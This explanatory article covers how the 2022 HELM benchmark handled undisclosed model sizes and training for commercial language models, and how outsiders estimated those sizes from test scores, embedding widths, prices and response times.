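# Undisclosed Model Sizes and Training in the 2022 Benchmark Comparisons of Commercial Language Models

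## Model size, post-training and the HELM benchmark

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and generates a continuation. Between 2020 and 2022, the number usually used to describe a model was its parameter count, a measure of its size. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Researchers often compared models by relating their test scores to their parameter counts. But the developers of several commercial models had published neither the parameter count nor a full account of the training. Both gaps affect the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a benchmark that a Stanford University team published in November 2022 after giving 30 models the same tests.

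### Parameters, base models and post-training

Parameters are the numerical weights inside a model, which training adjusts. Their number depends almost entirely on the model's shape. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates it for the transformer, the standard design of a language model, as N ≈ 12 × n × d², where n is the number of layers and d is the width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token (a word or word fragment). GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula gives 174 billion, close to the official 175 billion. The formula leaves out the embeddings, a table that turns tokens into numbers. These add little to the total in a large model, but for the smallest version of GPT-3, with 12 layers and a width of 768, the formula gives 85 million against an official 125 million. Customers who can only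 send text to a model and read its replies cannot count its parameters, as someone with the weights could.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model. OpenAI describes base models as "not trained with instruction following" on its product page for *davinci-002*, a later base model. A base model may continue a question with another question instead of answering it. Post-training is all training after pretraining. One form is instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly.

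Post-training changes the values of a model's weights but normally not their number, so a parameter count doesn't show whether or how a model was post-trained. HELM includes both Google's T5 and T0++, which the BigScience research project made by training T5 further on a mixture of 55 datasets. Both have 11B parameters, so a chart with size on its horizontal axis puts them at the same horizontal position.

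### Why researchers plotted scores against size

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on one collection of web text and measured their loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. When neither data nor computing power limited performance, the loss followed a power law, L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the parameter count and N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameter count reduces the loss by about 5%, and increasing it tenfold reduces the loss by about 16%.

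A lower loss matters little to users unless the model also gets better at tasks. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues trained eight models from 125M to 175B parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, and plotted average performance on 42 benchmarks against size. Performance rose steadily with size when the prompt held only an instruction, and faster in the few-shot setting, where the prompt also holds a handful of worked examples and the weights stay fixed. Brown and colleagues called the chart a heuristic and cautioned against reading it as "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself", but *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) published an adapted version for a wider readership. At a workshop on GPT-3, summarized in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021),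 one participant remarked that the growth of capability with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". On that view, a parameter count is an easy way to predict what a model will be able to do.

The evidence behind that view came from within model families. A family is a set of models meant to differ only in size. The GPT-3 series is the standard example, since its models shared the same kind of design, the same data and the same number of training tokens. A few settings still changed with size. The batch, which is the amount of text the model processes between two updates of its weights, grew from 0.5 million tokens for the smallest model to 2 million for the 13B one, and the learning rate, which is the size of each update, fell to a sixth. Training a larger model properly involves such adjustments, so it is fair to credit the trend to size.

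Models in the same family sometimes differ in more than size. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, trained its 17B-parameter model J1-Grande later than the other two J1 models in HELM, and with tweaks it did not disclose.

When scores rise with size across model families, size may not be the cause. HELM includes four models of nearly equal size from four developers: OpenAI's davinci (175B), Meta's OPT (175B), BigScience's BLOOM (176B) and AI21's J1-Jumbo (178B). BigScience trained BLOOM on 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Meta trained OPT on several large text collections, including Reddit conversations, and AI21 has not disclosed its data. If these four score differently on an English test, size cannot be the reason. Models of unequal size also differ in training, but the effects are harder to distinguish from those of size. An upward slope may mean that more parameters help,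 or that the developers who could afford large models also had better data or did more post-training. Scaling laws do not resolve this, because their slopes differ between training regimes. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a power law as a local empirical model and not as a universal theorem.

Within a family, knowing how the models rank by size is often enough to tell whether accuracy rises with size. Comparing models across families requires parameter counts to place them on a common axis, and some information about their training to judge what else might explain the result.

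### What HELM measured

Before HELM, published results allowed little comparison of any kind. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that the average model had published results on only 17.9% of their core tests. The original papers on T5 and a 52B model from Anthropic had no datasets in common. Liang and colleagues raised the coverage to 96.0%, which required about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours of processor time for the downloadable ones.

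The benchmark consists of scenarios, each made up of one task and its data. The 16 core scenarios are all in English. Nine test question answering, two information retrieval and two summarisation, and there is one each for sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and miscellaneous text classification. The researchers measured up to seven categories of metric for each core scenario, namely accuracy, calibration (whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right), robustness (whether its answers stay accurate despite changes such as typing errors), fairness (whether they stay accurate despite changes such as a switch of dialect), bias, toxicity and efficiency. They covered 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric. A further 26 scenarios test particular skills and risks, including reasoning and the reproduction of copyrighted text.

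All models received the same prompts. By default, a prompt contained five worked examples, or fewer if five would not fit, followed by the item to solve. The researchers repeated the runs with three different sets of examples. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform prompts do not suit every model equally well. BigScience had designed T0++ to work without examples. The format of a multiple-choice question could also greatly affect scores. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a passage, OPT (175B) scored 79.1% when each answer came in a separate prompt without examples. It scored 30.2%, little better than guessing, when all the answers appeared together in a five-example prompt.

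The 30 models came from 12 organisations, and the researchers had three levels of access to them:

- Ten models were open, meaning that anyone could download the full weights.
- Seventeen were limited-access. Outsiders could query them through a company's paid interface (an API, or application programming interface) but could not download or inspect them. The term "API model" refers to this group, and ten of the seventeen were OpenAI's.
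- Three were closed to the public, and their owners, Anthropic and the partnership of Microsoft and NVIDIA, gave the researchers access for the study.

To run the same test at all three levels, Liang and colleagues treated every model as a black box that takes in text and returns text with probabilities attached, and they assumed nothing about how it was built. The accuracy figures for a model of unknown size and training are therefore as sound as those for any other model. The missing facts matter only when someone tries to explain the scores by size.

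### The win rate

Each of the sixteen scenarios produces its own ranking of the models. To combine these rankings, Liang and colleagues computed a win rate for each model on each metric. The win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins against all other models across all scenarios.

Suppose only two models, A and B, are compared on three scenarios. A gets 60%, 71% and 40% of the items right, and B gets 58%, 70% and 55%. A wins the first two scenarios and loses the third, so its win rate for accuracy is 2/3, or 67%, and B's is 33%. B still has the better average accuracy, 61% against 57%, because the win rate counts a lead of one point the same as a lead of fifteen and the average does not.

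The same thing happens in the real data. On one question-answering scenario, in which models had no source passage to consult, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 38.9%, Microsoft and NVIDIA's TNLG v2 (530B) 38.5% and Anthropic's model (52B) 28.7%. The OpenAI model was credited with one win over each of the others.

A model that ranked first in every scenario would have a win rate of 100%, and a model with a win rate of 50% wins half its comparisons. The win rate also depends on which other models are in the pool, since a model wins more easily against weak ones. HELM's pool for the core scenarios had 28 models, because the researchers ran two models specialised in computer code only on reasoning tasks. Each model therefore had at most 432 comparisons, against 27 other models on each of 16 scenarios.

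### OpenAI's models in 2022

OpenAI opened its text-completion interface in June 2020, according to its 2023 announcement *GPT-4 API general availability*, which also lists the older models it was about to retire. Customers chose a model by name and price. The models belonged to three series, and the HELM researchers tested ten of the models.

| Series | Models in HELM | Training after pretraining |
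|---|---|---|
| Base | ada, babbage, curie, davinci | None |
| text- | text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 | Further training to follow instructions |
| code- | code-cushman-001, code-davinci-002 | Further training on source code |

OpenAI's ada, babbage, curie and davinci tiers rose in price and, users presumed, in model size. The bills that Liang and colleagues report work out to about $0.40 per million tokens for ada, $0.50 for babbage, $2 for curie and $20 for davinci, with the same rates for the text- models in each tier. The matching names and prices suggested that text-davinci-002 was the 175B davinci with some post-training, but OpenAI's catalogue did not confirm this, since tier names were product labels that the company could apply to any model.

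The study covered four models in the text- series. OpenAI's list also includes text-davinci-001, text-davinci-003, and two instruction-following models with older-style names, davinci-instruct-beta and curie-instruct-beta. (The davinci-002 of 2023 is a different model from text-davinci-002. It is a base model that OpenAI offered as a replacement for curie and davinci.) The code- models are collectively called Codex. Liang and colleagues describe them as GPT-3 models trained further on code from 54 million public GitHub repositories, but add that the Codex models in OpenAI's published research may not be quite the ones the company sold.

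HELM's researchers at first called OpenAI's text- models InstructGPT, the name OpenAI had given to a set of models it made by tuning GPT-3 with human feedback. They later preferred the product names because the models on sale differed significantly from the ones in the InstructGPT paper. They asked OpenAI how the text- and code- models were trained, when they were released and how large they were, but received no formal confirmation. In *Language Models are Changing AI*, the post that launched the benchmark, Bommasani, Liang and Lee wrote that they did not know how the model they then called InstructGPT davinci v2 was trained, even though they could probe its behaviour through the interface.

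In the HELM benchmark, text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons on accuracy and came first in all nine question-answering scenarios. The HELM researchers could not confirm how many parameters it had or how it had been trained.

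## What HELM recorded about each model

HELM describes its 30 models in two places. A table in the paper lists each model's developer, parameter count, access level, testing cost and context window (the most text it can take in at once, in tokens). An appendix describes each model family in a short paragraph and names the source for its size and release date. The table has no column for training data or post-training, so readers have to look for those in the appendix.

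The revised, peer-reviewed version of the paper gives a parameter count for 25 of the models and lists the count as "Unknown" for the other five. Those five, all from OpenAI, are text-davinci-002, text-curie-001, text-babbage-001, text-ada-001 and code-davinci-002.

### Where the sizes came from

Sorting the models by the source that Liang and colleagues cite for their size gives the following groups:

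| Source of the size | Models | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A paper or post by the developers | T5, T0++, UL2, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, OPT (66B and 175B), BLOOM, GLM, Anthropic's 52B model, OpenAI's four base models | 14 |
| The developer's website or code repository | AI21's three J1 models, Yandex's YaLM | 4 |
| The developer's word to the researchers | Cohere's four models, Microsoft and NVIDIA's two TNLG v2 models | 6 |
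| None | OpenAI's four text- models and two code- models | 6 |

Outsiders could check the sizes of only the ten open models. For the other 15 with a listed size, they had to trust the developer. The HELM researchers relied on Cohere for its models and, for TNLG v2, on Microsoft employees who had co-written the paper introducing the model.

A model's access level was a poor guide to whether the researchers knew its size. They knew the sizes of all three models that were closed to the public. The only sizes they lacked were those of five models that OpenAI was selling to customers.

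OpenAI's base models are in the first row of the table because the appendix cites Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper for their sizes. The sizes are 350M for ada, 1.3B for babbage, 6.7B for curie and 175B for davinci. But the paper identifies its eight models by size, while ada, babbage, curie and davinci are names of API products. The appendix cites no source for which four of the eight models OpenAI was selling, though outsiders had made their own estimates. Counting only sources that connect a size to the product on sale, HELM had one for all 20 models from other developers and for none of OpenAI's ten.

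The first version of the HELM paper also used model sizes to estimate how much energy OpenAI had used to train its base models. It started from a published figure of 1,287 megawatt-hours for davinci and scaled it down in proportion to size, which gave 49.2 for curie, 9.8 for babbage and 2.6 for ada. If curie were really the 13B model from the GPT-3 paper, its estimate would be almost twice as high. HELM made no such estimate for the text- models.

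Liang and colleagues cite no source for one size in the revised table, the 12B listed for code-cushman-001. In the appendix, they still write that OpenAI had not formally confirmed the sizes of the code- models.

The prices in the table are of limited help in estimating the missing model sizes. Testing cost about $2 per million tokens for both curie, listed at 6.7B parameters, and code-cushman-001, listed at 12B. Testing Cohere's smallest model (410M parameters) and its largest (52.4B) cost $1,743 each.

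### From "175B*" to "Unknown"

When HELM first appeared, on 16 November 2022, its table had sizes for all four text- models. The researchers then called text-davinci-002 "InstructGPT davinci v2 (175B*)", and the other three names had the same form. The entries for OpenAI's tuned models changed as follows:

| Model | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 175B* | Unknown |
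| text-curie-001 | 6.7B* | Unknown |
| text-babbage-001 | 1.3B* | Unknown |
| text-ada-001 | 350M* | Unknown |
| code-davinci-002 | Unknown | Unknown |
| code-cushman-001 | Unknown | 12B |

According to the first table's caption, the asterisk meant "we believe the associated OpenAI models are this size", but the researchers knew of no explicit confirmation. The starred figures match those for the base models in the same price tiers.

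In the appendix to the first version, the researchers were more cautious than in the table. They cited the InstructGPT paper for the models' sizes and release dates, but warned that the models in that paper were "reported to not be the models we evaluate". In a footnote, they cited a Twitter post by Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI, for this. By their own account, the paper they cited for the size of text-davinci-002 probably described a different model.

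In the revised version, Liang and colleagues removed the starred sizes and the InstructGPT names, and a footnote in the appendix pointed to OpenAI's index of its models for researchers. They reported the same lack of formal confirmation from OpenAI in both versions of the appendix, so they appear to have adopted a stricter standard for printing a size.

The change mattered in practice because HELM normally prints a model's size as part of its name, as in "davinci (175B)". In the first version, the size and its asterisk appeared wherever the name did, including in charts, and anyone who copied the size without the asterisk would have presented a belief as fact. The revised version gives the name text-davinci-002 without a size.

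The revised text keeps some of the earlier assumption. In their first headline finding, Liang and colleagues call text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 "the much smaller OpenAI model variants", although the table lists all three sizes as unknown. They are probably right, but they are inferring this from names and prices.

"Unknown" later became a common entry in such tables. *VHELM* (2024), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, lists it for OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, among others.

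### Are the families "identical up to model scale"?

HELM sorted the 30 models into 16 families and described the models within a family as "identical up to model scale". A trend within a family can be credited to size only if that description is correct. Nine of the families have only one model in HELM, so the description matters for the other seven, which contain 21 models. HELM's own records contradict it for three of those seven families.

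AI21's J1 family consists of J1-Large (7.5B parameters), J1-Grande (17B) and J1-Jumbo (178B). In the appendix, Liang and colleagues single out J1-Grande as an exception because AI21 trained it later and made undisclosed tweaks. If J1-Grande scores nearly as well as J1-Jumbo, accuracy may level off after 17B parameters, or AI21 may have improved its training in the meantime. Comparing only J1-Large and J1-Jumbo avoids this problem, but two models are too few to show the shape of a trend.

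Among the text- models, text-davinci-002 has a context window of 4,000 tokens, and the other three have windows of 2,048. Post-training alone does not normally lengthen a context window, so this suggests that OpenAI had changed something else as well. The version number also differs, 002 instead of 001. The two code- models differ in the same two ways, with a window of 4,000 tokens for code-davinci-002 and 2,048 for code-cushman-001.

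The context window can affect the scores directly because it limits how many of the five worked examples fit into a prompt. If a test item alone is too long, the researchers cut it short. On a scenario with long passages, text-davinci-002 could therefore receive more examples, or more of the passage, than text-curie-001. Some of the difference between their scores may come from the longer prompt.

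HELM's records don't show whether Cohere trained its four models the same way. The largest model's name includes the version date 9 June 2022, and the other three names include 20 July 2022. Cohere may have changed its training between those dates, but it published nothing about how it trained any of the four.

The remaining families are OPT, TNLG v2 and the GPT-3 base models. The appendix lists no differences within them other than size, and the GPT-3 paper documents the few training settings that OpenAI adjusted for larger models. These three families are therefore the best in HELM for studying the effect of size alone. They contain eight of the 30 models, but the sizes of the four OpenAI models depend on matching product names to models in the GPT-3 paper.

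### Training data

A developer could publish a model's exact size without disclosing how it was trained. Liang and colleagues write that Cohere, like AI21, used undisclosed data, and that it trained its models "in an undisclosed fashion". These two companies account for seven of the 17 API models HELM tested. Another six were OpenAI's text- and code- models, whose training procedure the company had not confirmed. The remaining four, the GPT-3 base models, were the only ones whose developer had described the training procedure in any detail.

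Developers that released their models' weights did not always fully disclose their training data either. Yandex trained YaLM on 1.7 terabytes of English and Russian text. The English part was the Pile, a public collection that several other developers also used, but the Russian part came mostly from the index of Yandex's search engine, which outsiders cannot inspect. Tsinghua University trained GLM on the Pile and on several Chinese collections that it did not identify. Liang and colleagues name only three notable exceptions to the general lack of information about training data: BLOOM, whose training text anyone can search online, and GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, both trained on the Pile.

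Cohere's largest model (52.4B parameters) and Anthropic's (52B), for example, are almost the same size. Anthropic had reported in a paper that it trained its model further on human preferences and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. If Anthropic's model scores higher, this post-training is an obvious possible cause. But Cohere may have done its own post-training, used worse data, or trained for less time, and HELM did not record enough to rule out any of these.

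### Contamination by presumed descent

Missing information about training also makes it difficult to check for contamination, which usually means that the training data contained the test questions. Liang and colleagues also count training on other data from the same distribution as the test questions, even when the developer did it on purpose. They do so because HELM is meant to measure what a model can do after being given five examples, and a model already trained on thousands of similar examples is not being tested under the same conditions.

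HELM includes a table of known cases in which a model's training data contained test data. Each entry pairs a model with a scenario and is graded strong or weak, where weak means that the model saw only a small amount of test data. All ten OpenAI models have weak entries for the same six scenarios, all of them question-answering tests. For the base models, the evidence comes from the GPT-3 paper. The researchers had no direct evidence for the text- and code- models, so they inferred the overlap from the models' descent from GPT-3. GPT-3's training data overlapped with the tests, the InstructGPT and Codex papers describe models that OpenAI made from GPT-3, and the researchers assumed the commercial models were of that kind. Of the table's 75 entries, 36 depend on this reasoning.

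The assumption about the products is the weak point, since the models with names beginning "text-" were not the ones in the InstructGPT paper. Liang and colleagues had stopped giving text-davinci-002 a size of 175B on the assumption that it was a tuned version of the original GPT-3, but they kept a contamination warning based on the same assumption. There is a case for treating the two differently, since an unnecessary warning does less harm than a wrong number, but both inferences depend on that assumption.

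Even if that belief is correct, the list of warnings may be too short. A model keeps the contamination of the model it was derived from, and further training can add more. T5 has no entries in the table, but T0++, which BigScience derived from T5, has strong entries for six scenarios, based on BigScience's own paper. OpenAI could have introduced contamination in the same way when it tuned text-davinci-002, but the researchers had no description of the tuning data, so they could not check.

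The warnings cover six of the nine question-answering scenarios in which text-davinci-002 came first. They do not explain its lead over davinci, which has the same six warnings. They could explain some of its lead over other developers' models, but the table is a poor basis for that comparison because a missing entry may only mean that the developer published nothing. No AI21 or Cohere model has an entry. Neither does GLM, although according to the appendix about 5% of its training text was task data, some of it from the project that produced T0++.

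### Systems that could change during the test

For 20 of the 30 models, Liang and colleagues sent their prompts to a system that the provider operated and could update at any time. For open models, they ran fixed weights. They note that providers differed in how well they labelled versions and published changes. The researchers reported version labels where they existed, which is why Cohere's model names include dates. They also recorded when they sent their queries and released those records with the results.

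HELM also had to assume that the models stayed the same throughout the evaluation. It expected any changes to be gradual and unlikely to make scores jump sharply. It acknowledged reports of unexpected non-determinism, in which a model gives different outputs for the same input. A customer who gets different outputs cannot easily tell whether the provider has replaced the model or the system is inconsistent.

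Faults in a provider's system also left gaps in the results. AI21's API returned incorrect probabilities for some outputs, so the researchers published no calibration results for the J1 models. Another error prevented them from testing J1-Jumbo and J1-Grande on one of the question-answering scenarios. They expected AI21 to fix it, so a later test would use a slightly different system.

Because providers could update models without announcing it, the unknown sizes are harder to establish afterwards. Any parameter count that OpenAI published for text-davinci-002 in 2023 would apply to HELM's results only if the model behind that name had not changed since the tests. Repeating the tests would be one way to check, but Liang and colleagues warned that providers might withdraw the models, and in 2023 OpenAI announced that it would retire its older completion models.

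## How outsiders estimated the sizes behind the API names

By the end of 2022, outsiders could look for clues to the sizes of OpenAI's completion models in test scores, prices, response times and the length of the vectors that OpenAI's embedding service returned.

### Matching test scores

In 2021 Leo Gao of EleutherAI, the research group that built GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, compared the test scores of OpenAI's base models with those in the GPT-3 paper, which covers eight models of stated size. Gao ran ada, babbage, curie and davinci through the API on four of the same tests, using EleutherAI's testing software, and looked for the published model with the closest scores to each.

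In LAMBADA, one of the four tests, the model predicts the last word of a passage. The test gives two scores, accuracy and perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the word, so lower is better. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two options fits a gap in a sentence, and in PIQA it chooses which of two methods would achieve an everyday physical goal. The fourth test is HellaSwag, which HELM also used. The table shows the API models next to the published models relevant to the comparison.

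| Model | HellaSwag | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | PIQA | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 350M | 43.6% | 54.3% | 9.09 | 70.2% | 52.1% |
| **ada** | 43.4% | 51.6% | 9.95 | 70.5% | 52.9% |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 54.7% | 63.6% | 5.44 | 75.1% | 58.7% |
| **babbage** | 54.5% | 62.4% | 5.58 | 75.5% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 62.8% | 67.1% | 4.60 | 75.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 67.4% | 70.3% | 4.00 | 78.0% | 64.5% |
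| **curie** | 68.5% | 68.5% | 4.00 | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3 13B | 70.9% | 72.5% | 3.56 | 78.5% | 67.9% |
| GPT-3 175B | 78.9% | 76.2% | 3.00 | 81.0% | 70.2% |
| **davinci** | 78.1% | 74.8% | 2.97 | 80.4% | 70.2% |

Gao estimated the sizes as 350M for ada, 1.3B for babbage, 6.7B for curie and 175B for davinci. Of the 20 scores, 18 are closest to those of the model of the estimated size. Curie's HellaSwag score of 68.5%, for example, is 1.1 points above the 6.7B model's and 2.4 points below the 13B model's, and its LAMBADA perplexity equals the 6.7B model's to two decimal places. The two exceptions are curie's LAMBADA accuracy, which is slightly closer to the 2.7B model's than to the 6.7B model's, and babbage's PIQA score, which is closer to the 2.7B model's than to the 1.3B model's.

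Gao wrote that "this isn't ironclad evidence that the models are those sizes, but it's pretty suggestive". He expected some mismatch because his versions of the tests differed slightly from OpenAI's, and because OpenAI was probably still adjusting the models it sold. The LAMBADA accuracies fit the first explanation. All four API models scored 1.2 to 2.7 points below the published models they otherwise resemble, and such a consistent shortfall is more likely to come from the test than from four separate changes to the models.

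Differences in prompt format can greatly distort these size estimates. The published figures in the table come from prompts without worked examples. When the prompt contains examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, the 175B model's LAMBADA accuracy rises from 76.2% to 86.4%. This ten-point gain is larger than the difference between the 6.7B and 175B models in the table, so a tester whose prompt format differed from the published one could have misjudged a model's size by a factor of 26 or more.

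Even with the right format, the method is better at choosing among the eight published models than at measuring size. None of those models is between 13B and 175B. If HellaSwag scores rise linearly with the logarithm of size between those two, davinci's 78.1% corresponds to about 135B. The same calculation for curie gives about 8.3B from HellaSwag and about 4B from LAMBADA accuracy. Gao's more exact figures therefore depend on the assumption that OpenAI was selling models from the paper, which was reasonable because OpenAI opened the API the same year it published the paper.

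### Why score matching fails after tuning

Score matching also assumes that the API model and the published models had the same training, so that only size could make their scores differ. Post-training breaks that assumption because it can raise a model's score without making the model larger.

OpenAI's embedding models show how large the resulting error can be. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a computer can search or classify texts by comparing their vectors. In *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*, Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained such models in four stated sizes, then trained each one further on pairs of sentences in which one either followed from the other or contradicted it. The table gives the models' average scores on seven classification tasks and on a set of sentence-similarity tasks,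 before and after this tuning.

| Size | Classification, before | Classification, after | Similarity, before | Similarity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300M | 88.4 | 89.3 | 65.9 | 79.8 |
| 1.2B | 89.9 | 91.1 | 67.9 | 80.1 |
| 6B | 90.9 | 91.5 | 70.0 | 80.1 |
| 175B | 91.8 | 92.2 | 71.1 | 80.3 |

After tuning, the 1.2B model scored 91.1 on classification, slightly more than the untuned 6B model. Someone estimating its size from the untuned models' scores would have guessed more than 6B, which is more than five times its actual size. The method would have failed on the similarity tasks, where the tuned 300M model scored well above the untuned 175B model, and the four tuned models scored within half a point of each other, too close to estimate their sizes.

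HELM has a similar case among full language models. It ranked Anthropic's tuned 52B model in the top three for accuracy, close to Microsoft and NVIDIA's TNLG v2, which has 530B parameters and no instruction tuning. A model about a third of davinci's size could therefore achieve high accuracy on HELM, so the strong results of text-davinci-002 do not show that it had 175B parameters. To estimate its size properly from its scores, outsiders would have needed scores from models of known size with the same tuning, and OpenAI had published no such series for the models it was selling.

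### Reading the width from embeddings

OpenAI sold its embedding models under the same tier names as its completion models, and any customer could count the numbers in the vectors the embedding models returned. Microsoft resold the models through its cloud service, and a later documentation page for that service, *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, lists the vector lengths as 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage, 4,096 for curie and 12,288 for davinci.

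The length of each embedding is the width of the transformer that produced it, the quantity d in the formula for parameter counts. Neelakantan and colleagues explain that the model reads the text followed by a closing marker, and the embedding is the vector that the last layer produces at that marker.

The formula from Kaplan and colleagues uses the number of layers as well as the width. The GPT-3 paper describes exactly one model of each of these widths and gives its number of layers, which is 32 for curie's width of 4,096. The formula then gives 12 × 32 × 4,096², or 6.44 billion parameters. It leaves out the token table, which has one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and so adds 50,257 × 4,096, or 0.21 billion. The total is 6.65 billion, and the official figure is 6.7 billion. The estimates for the other tiers match their official figures equally well.

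| Tier | Width | Layers, if from the GPT-3 paper | 12 × layers × width² | Token table | Total | Size in the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 24 | 302M | 51M | 353M | 350M |
| babbage | 2,048 | 24 | 1.21B | 0.10B | 1.31B | 1.3B |
| curie | 4,096 | 32 | 6.44B | 0.21B | 6.65B | 6.7B |
| davinci | 12,288 | 96 | 174B | 0.6B | 175B | 175B |

This calculation helps with Curie, whose test scores were the least decisive. Those scores did not fully rule out 2.7B or 13B parameters, but the published models of those sizes have widths of 2,560 and 5,140, so neither could have produced a vector of 4,096 numbers without an extra step.

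The match would mean little if the layer counts were wrong. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model with a width of 4,288 and six layers. By the formula, it had about 1.3 billion parameters, a fifth of curie's presumed number, although it was slightly wider than curie. Its performance would not have revealed its unusual shape either, since its loss was within 3% of that of a 48-layer model with a width of 1,600 and a similar parameter count.

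However, there is good reason to accept the layer counts for the embedding models. Neelakantan and colleagues write that they started from the GPT-3 models rather than training their text-embedding models from scratch. They give the sizes as 300M, 1.2B, 6B and 175B for the same four widths. The first two are lower than in the GPT-3 paper but match the formula without the token table, so OpenAI probably left the table out of the count. Neelakantan and colleagues also describe two code-search models, with 300M and 1.2B parameters, and Microsoft lists code-search models in only two tiers, ada and babbage.

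All of this evidence concerns embedding models, such as text-similarity-curie-001. Applying it to the completion model curie means also assuming that OpenAI used the same GPT-3 model for the embedding and completion products in a tier. The calculation can't be applied to text-davinci-002, because the completion API returned text and probabilities, not vectors from inside the model, and no embedding model on Microsoft's list was a version of text-davinci-002.

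OpenAI did not always keep the same width within a tier, either. In late 2022 it released the embedding model text-embedding-ada-002. Its vectors had 1,536 numbers, while those of the earlier ada models had 1,024, as a participant pointed out in the OpenAI user forum thread *What version of GPT is `text-embedding-ada-002` based on?* In the GPT-3 paper, the 760M model has a width of 1,536 and is more than twice the size of ada. OpenAI did not say what the new model was derived from, so it may not have been a GPT-3 model at all. Still, a model numbered 002 could differ in shape from the 001 models of the same tier, which is a reason for caution about text-davinci-002.

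### Working out the price per token

A larger model needs more computation for each token, so it should cost more to run. If a company's prices follow its costs, two models with the same price should be of similar size. HELM's costs and token counts give the same price for both models in each of two tiers:

| Model | Cost | Tokens | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | $8,440 | 422.0 million | $20.00 |
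| text-davinci-002 | $9,337 | 466.9 million | $20.00 |
| curie | $846 | 423.0 million | $2.00 |
| text-curie-001 | $840 | 420.0 million | $2.00 |

The equal prices are consistent with equal sizes, but OpenAI's prices did not follow size closely. By Gao's estimates, babbage is 3.7 times as large as ada but cost only 1.25 times as much, and davinci is 26 times as large as curie but cost ten times as much. It would have been hard to infer the size of a model priced at $5 from its price.

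The scale works no better for other companies' models. AI21's J1-Jumbo is almost the same size as davinci but cost the researchers about $33 per million tokens. Cohere's four models ranged from 410M to 52.4B parameters, yet each cost $1,743 to test. Cohere apparently charged about 0.3 cents per query, since the number of queries was the same for all four models while the number of tokens varied by more than a million.

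Cohere's price works out to about $4.40 per million tokens, between OpenAI's prices for curie and davinci. Estimating Cohere's sizes from OpenAI's prices, again assuming that size and price both grow by steady factors, would have put all four models at about 20B. That is roughly 50 times the true size of the smallest model and less than half that of the largest.

Prices from a single company are a somewhat better guide to model size. If OpenAI had charged much less for text-davinci-002 than for davinci, that would have been a reason to doubt they were the same size. But OpenAI would probably have charged the davinci price for any model it sold under the davinci name, whatever its size, so the shared price adds little to the evidence of the shared name.

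### Timing the responses

Response time seems to offer a more direct measurement, because a customer can observe it without relying on the company's choice of names or prices. Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues (2023), in *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs*, worked out what determines it. A language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass and then needs another full pass for each further token of output. The time for an output of o tokens is therefore

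T = (time to process the prompt) + (o − 1) × g,

where g is the time for each additional token. Each additional token takes about 24 × n × d² arithmetic operations, with n layers of width d, which is twice the parameter count from the earlier formula. On identical equipment, g should therefore tend to rise with size. Customers can estimate g by keeping the length of the prompt fixed, requesting outputs of different lengths and dividing the extra time by the number of extra tokens.

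Narayanan and colleagues did this with commercial APIs in September and October 2022, using the fastest of several attempts to reduce the effect of other customers' traffic. For comparison, they built models with the published number of layers and width and ran them on Nvidia A100 chips with the same software throughout. They filled these copies with random weights, since the values of the weights do not affect the speed. Their results include four models that HELM also tested:

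| Model | Parameters | Seconds per additional token, reference equipment | Seconds per additional token, API |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Grande | 17B | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| Anthropic's model | 52B | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| davinci | 175B | 0.081 | 0.030 |
| J1-Jumbo | 178B | 0.064 | 0.042 |

On the reference equipment, the two smaller models were faster than the two larger ones. Even there, size was not the only influence on speed, since davinci was slower than the slightly larger J1-Jumbo. One likely reason is that a model's layers must run one after another, and davinci has 96 layers while J1-Jumbo has 76.

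Through the APIs, davinci was almost twice as fast as Anthropic's model, which has less than a third as many parameters. Anyone estimating size from speed would have thought davinci was the smaller model. Narayanan and colleagues attribute davinci's speed to how OpenAI served it, and they mention stored answers to repeated queries and better handling of heavy traffic as possible reasons. OpenAI's API also took an estimated 0.045 seconds to process a 512-token prompt but only 0.033 seconds to process a 1,024-token prompt, which requires about twice as much computation. At least one of these times must reflect something other than the model, which supports their explanation.

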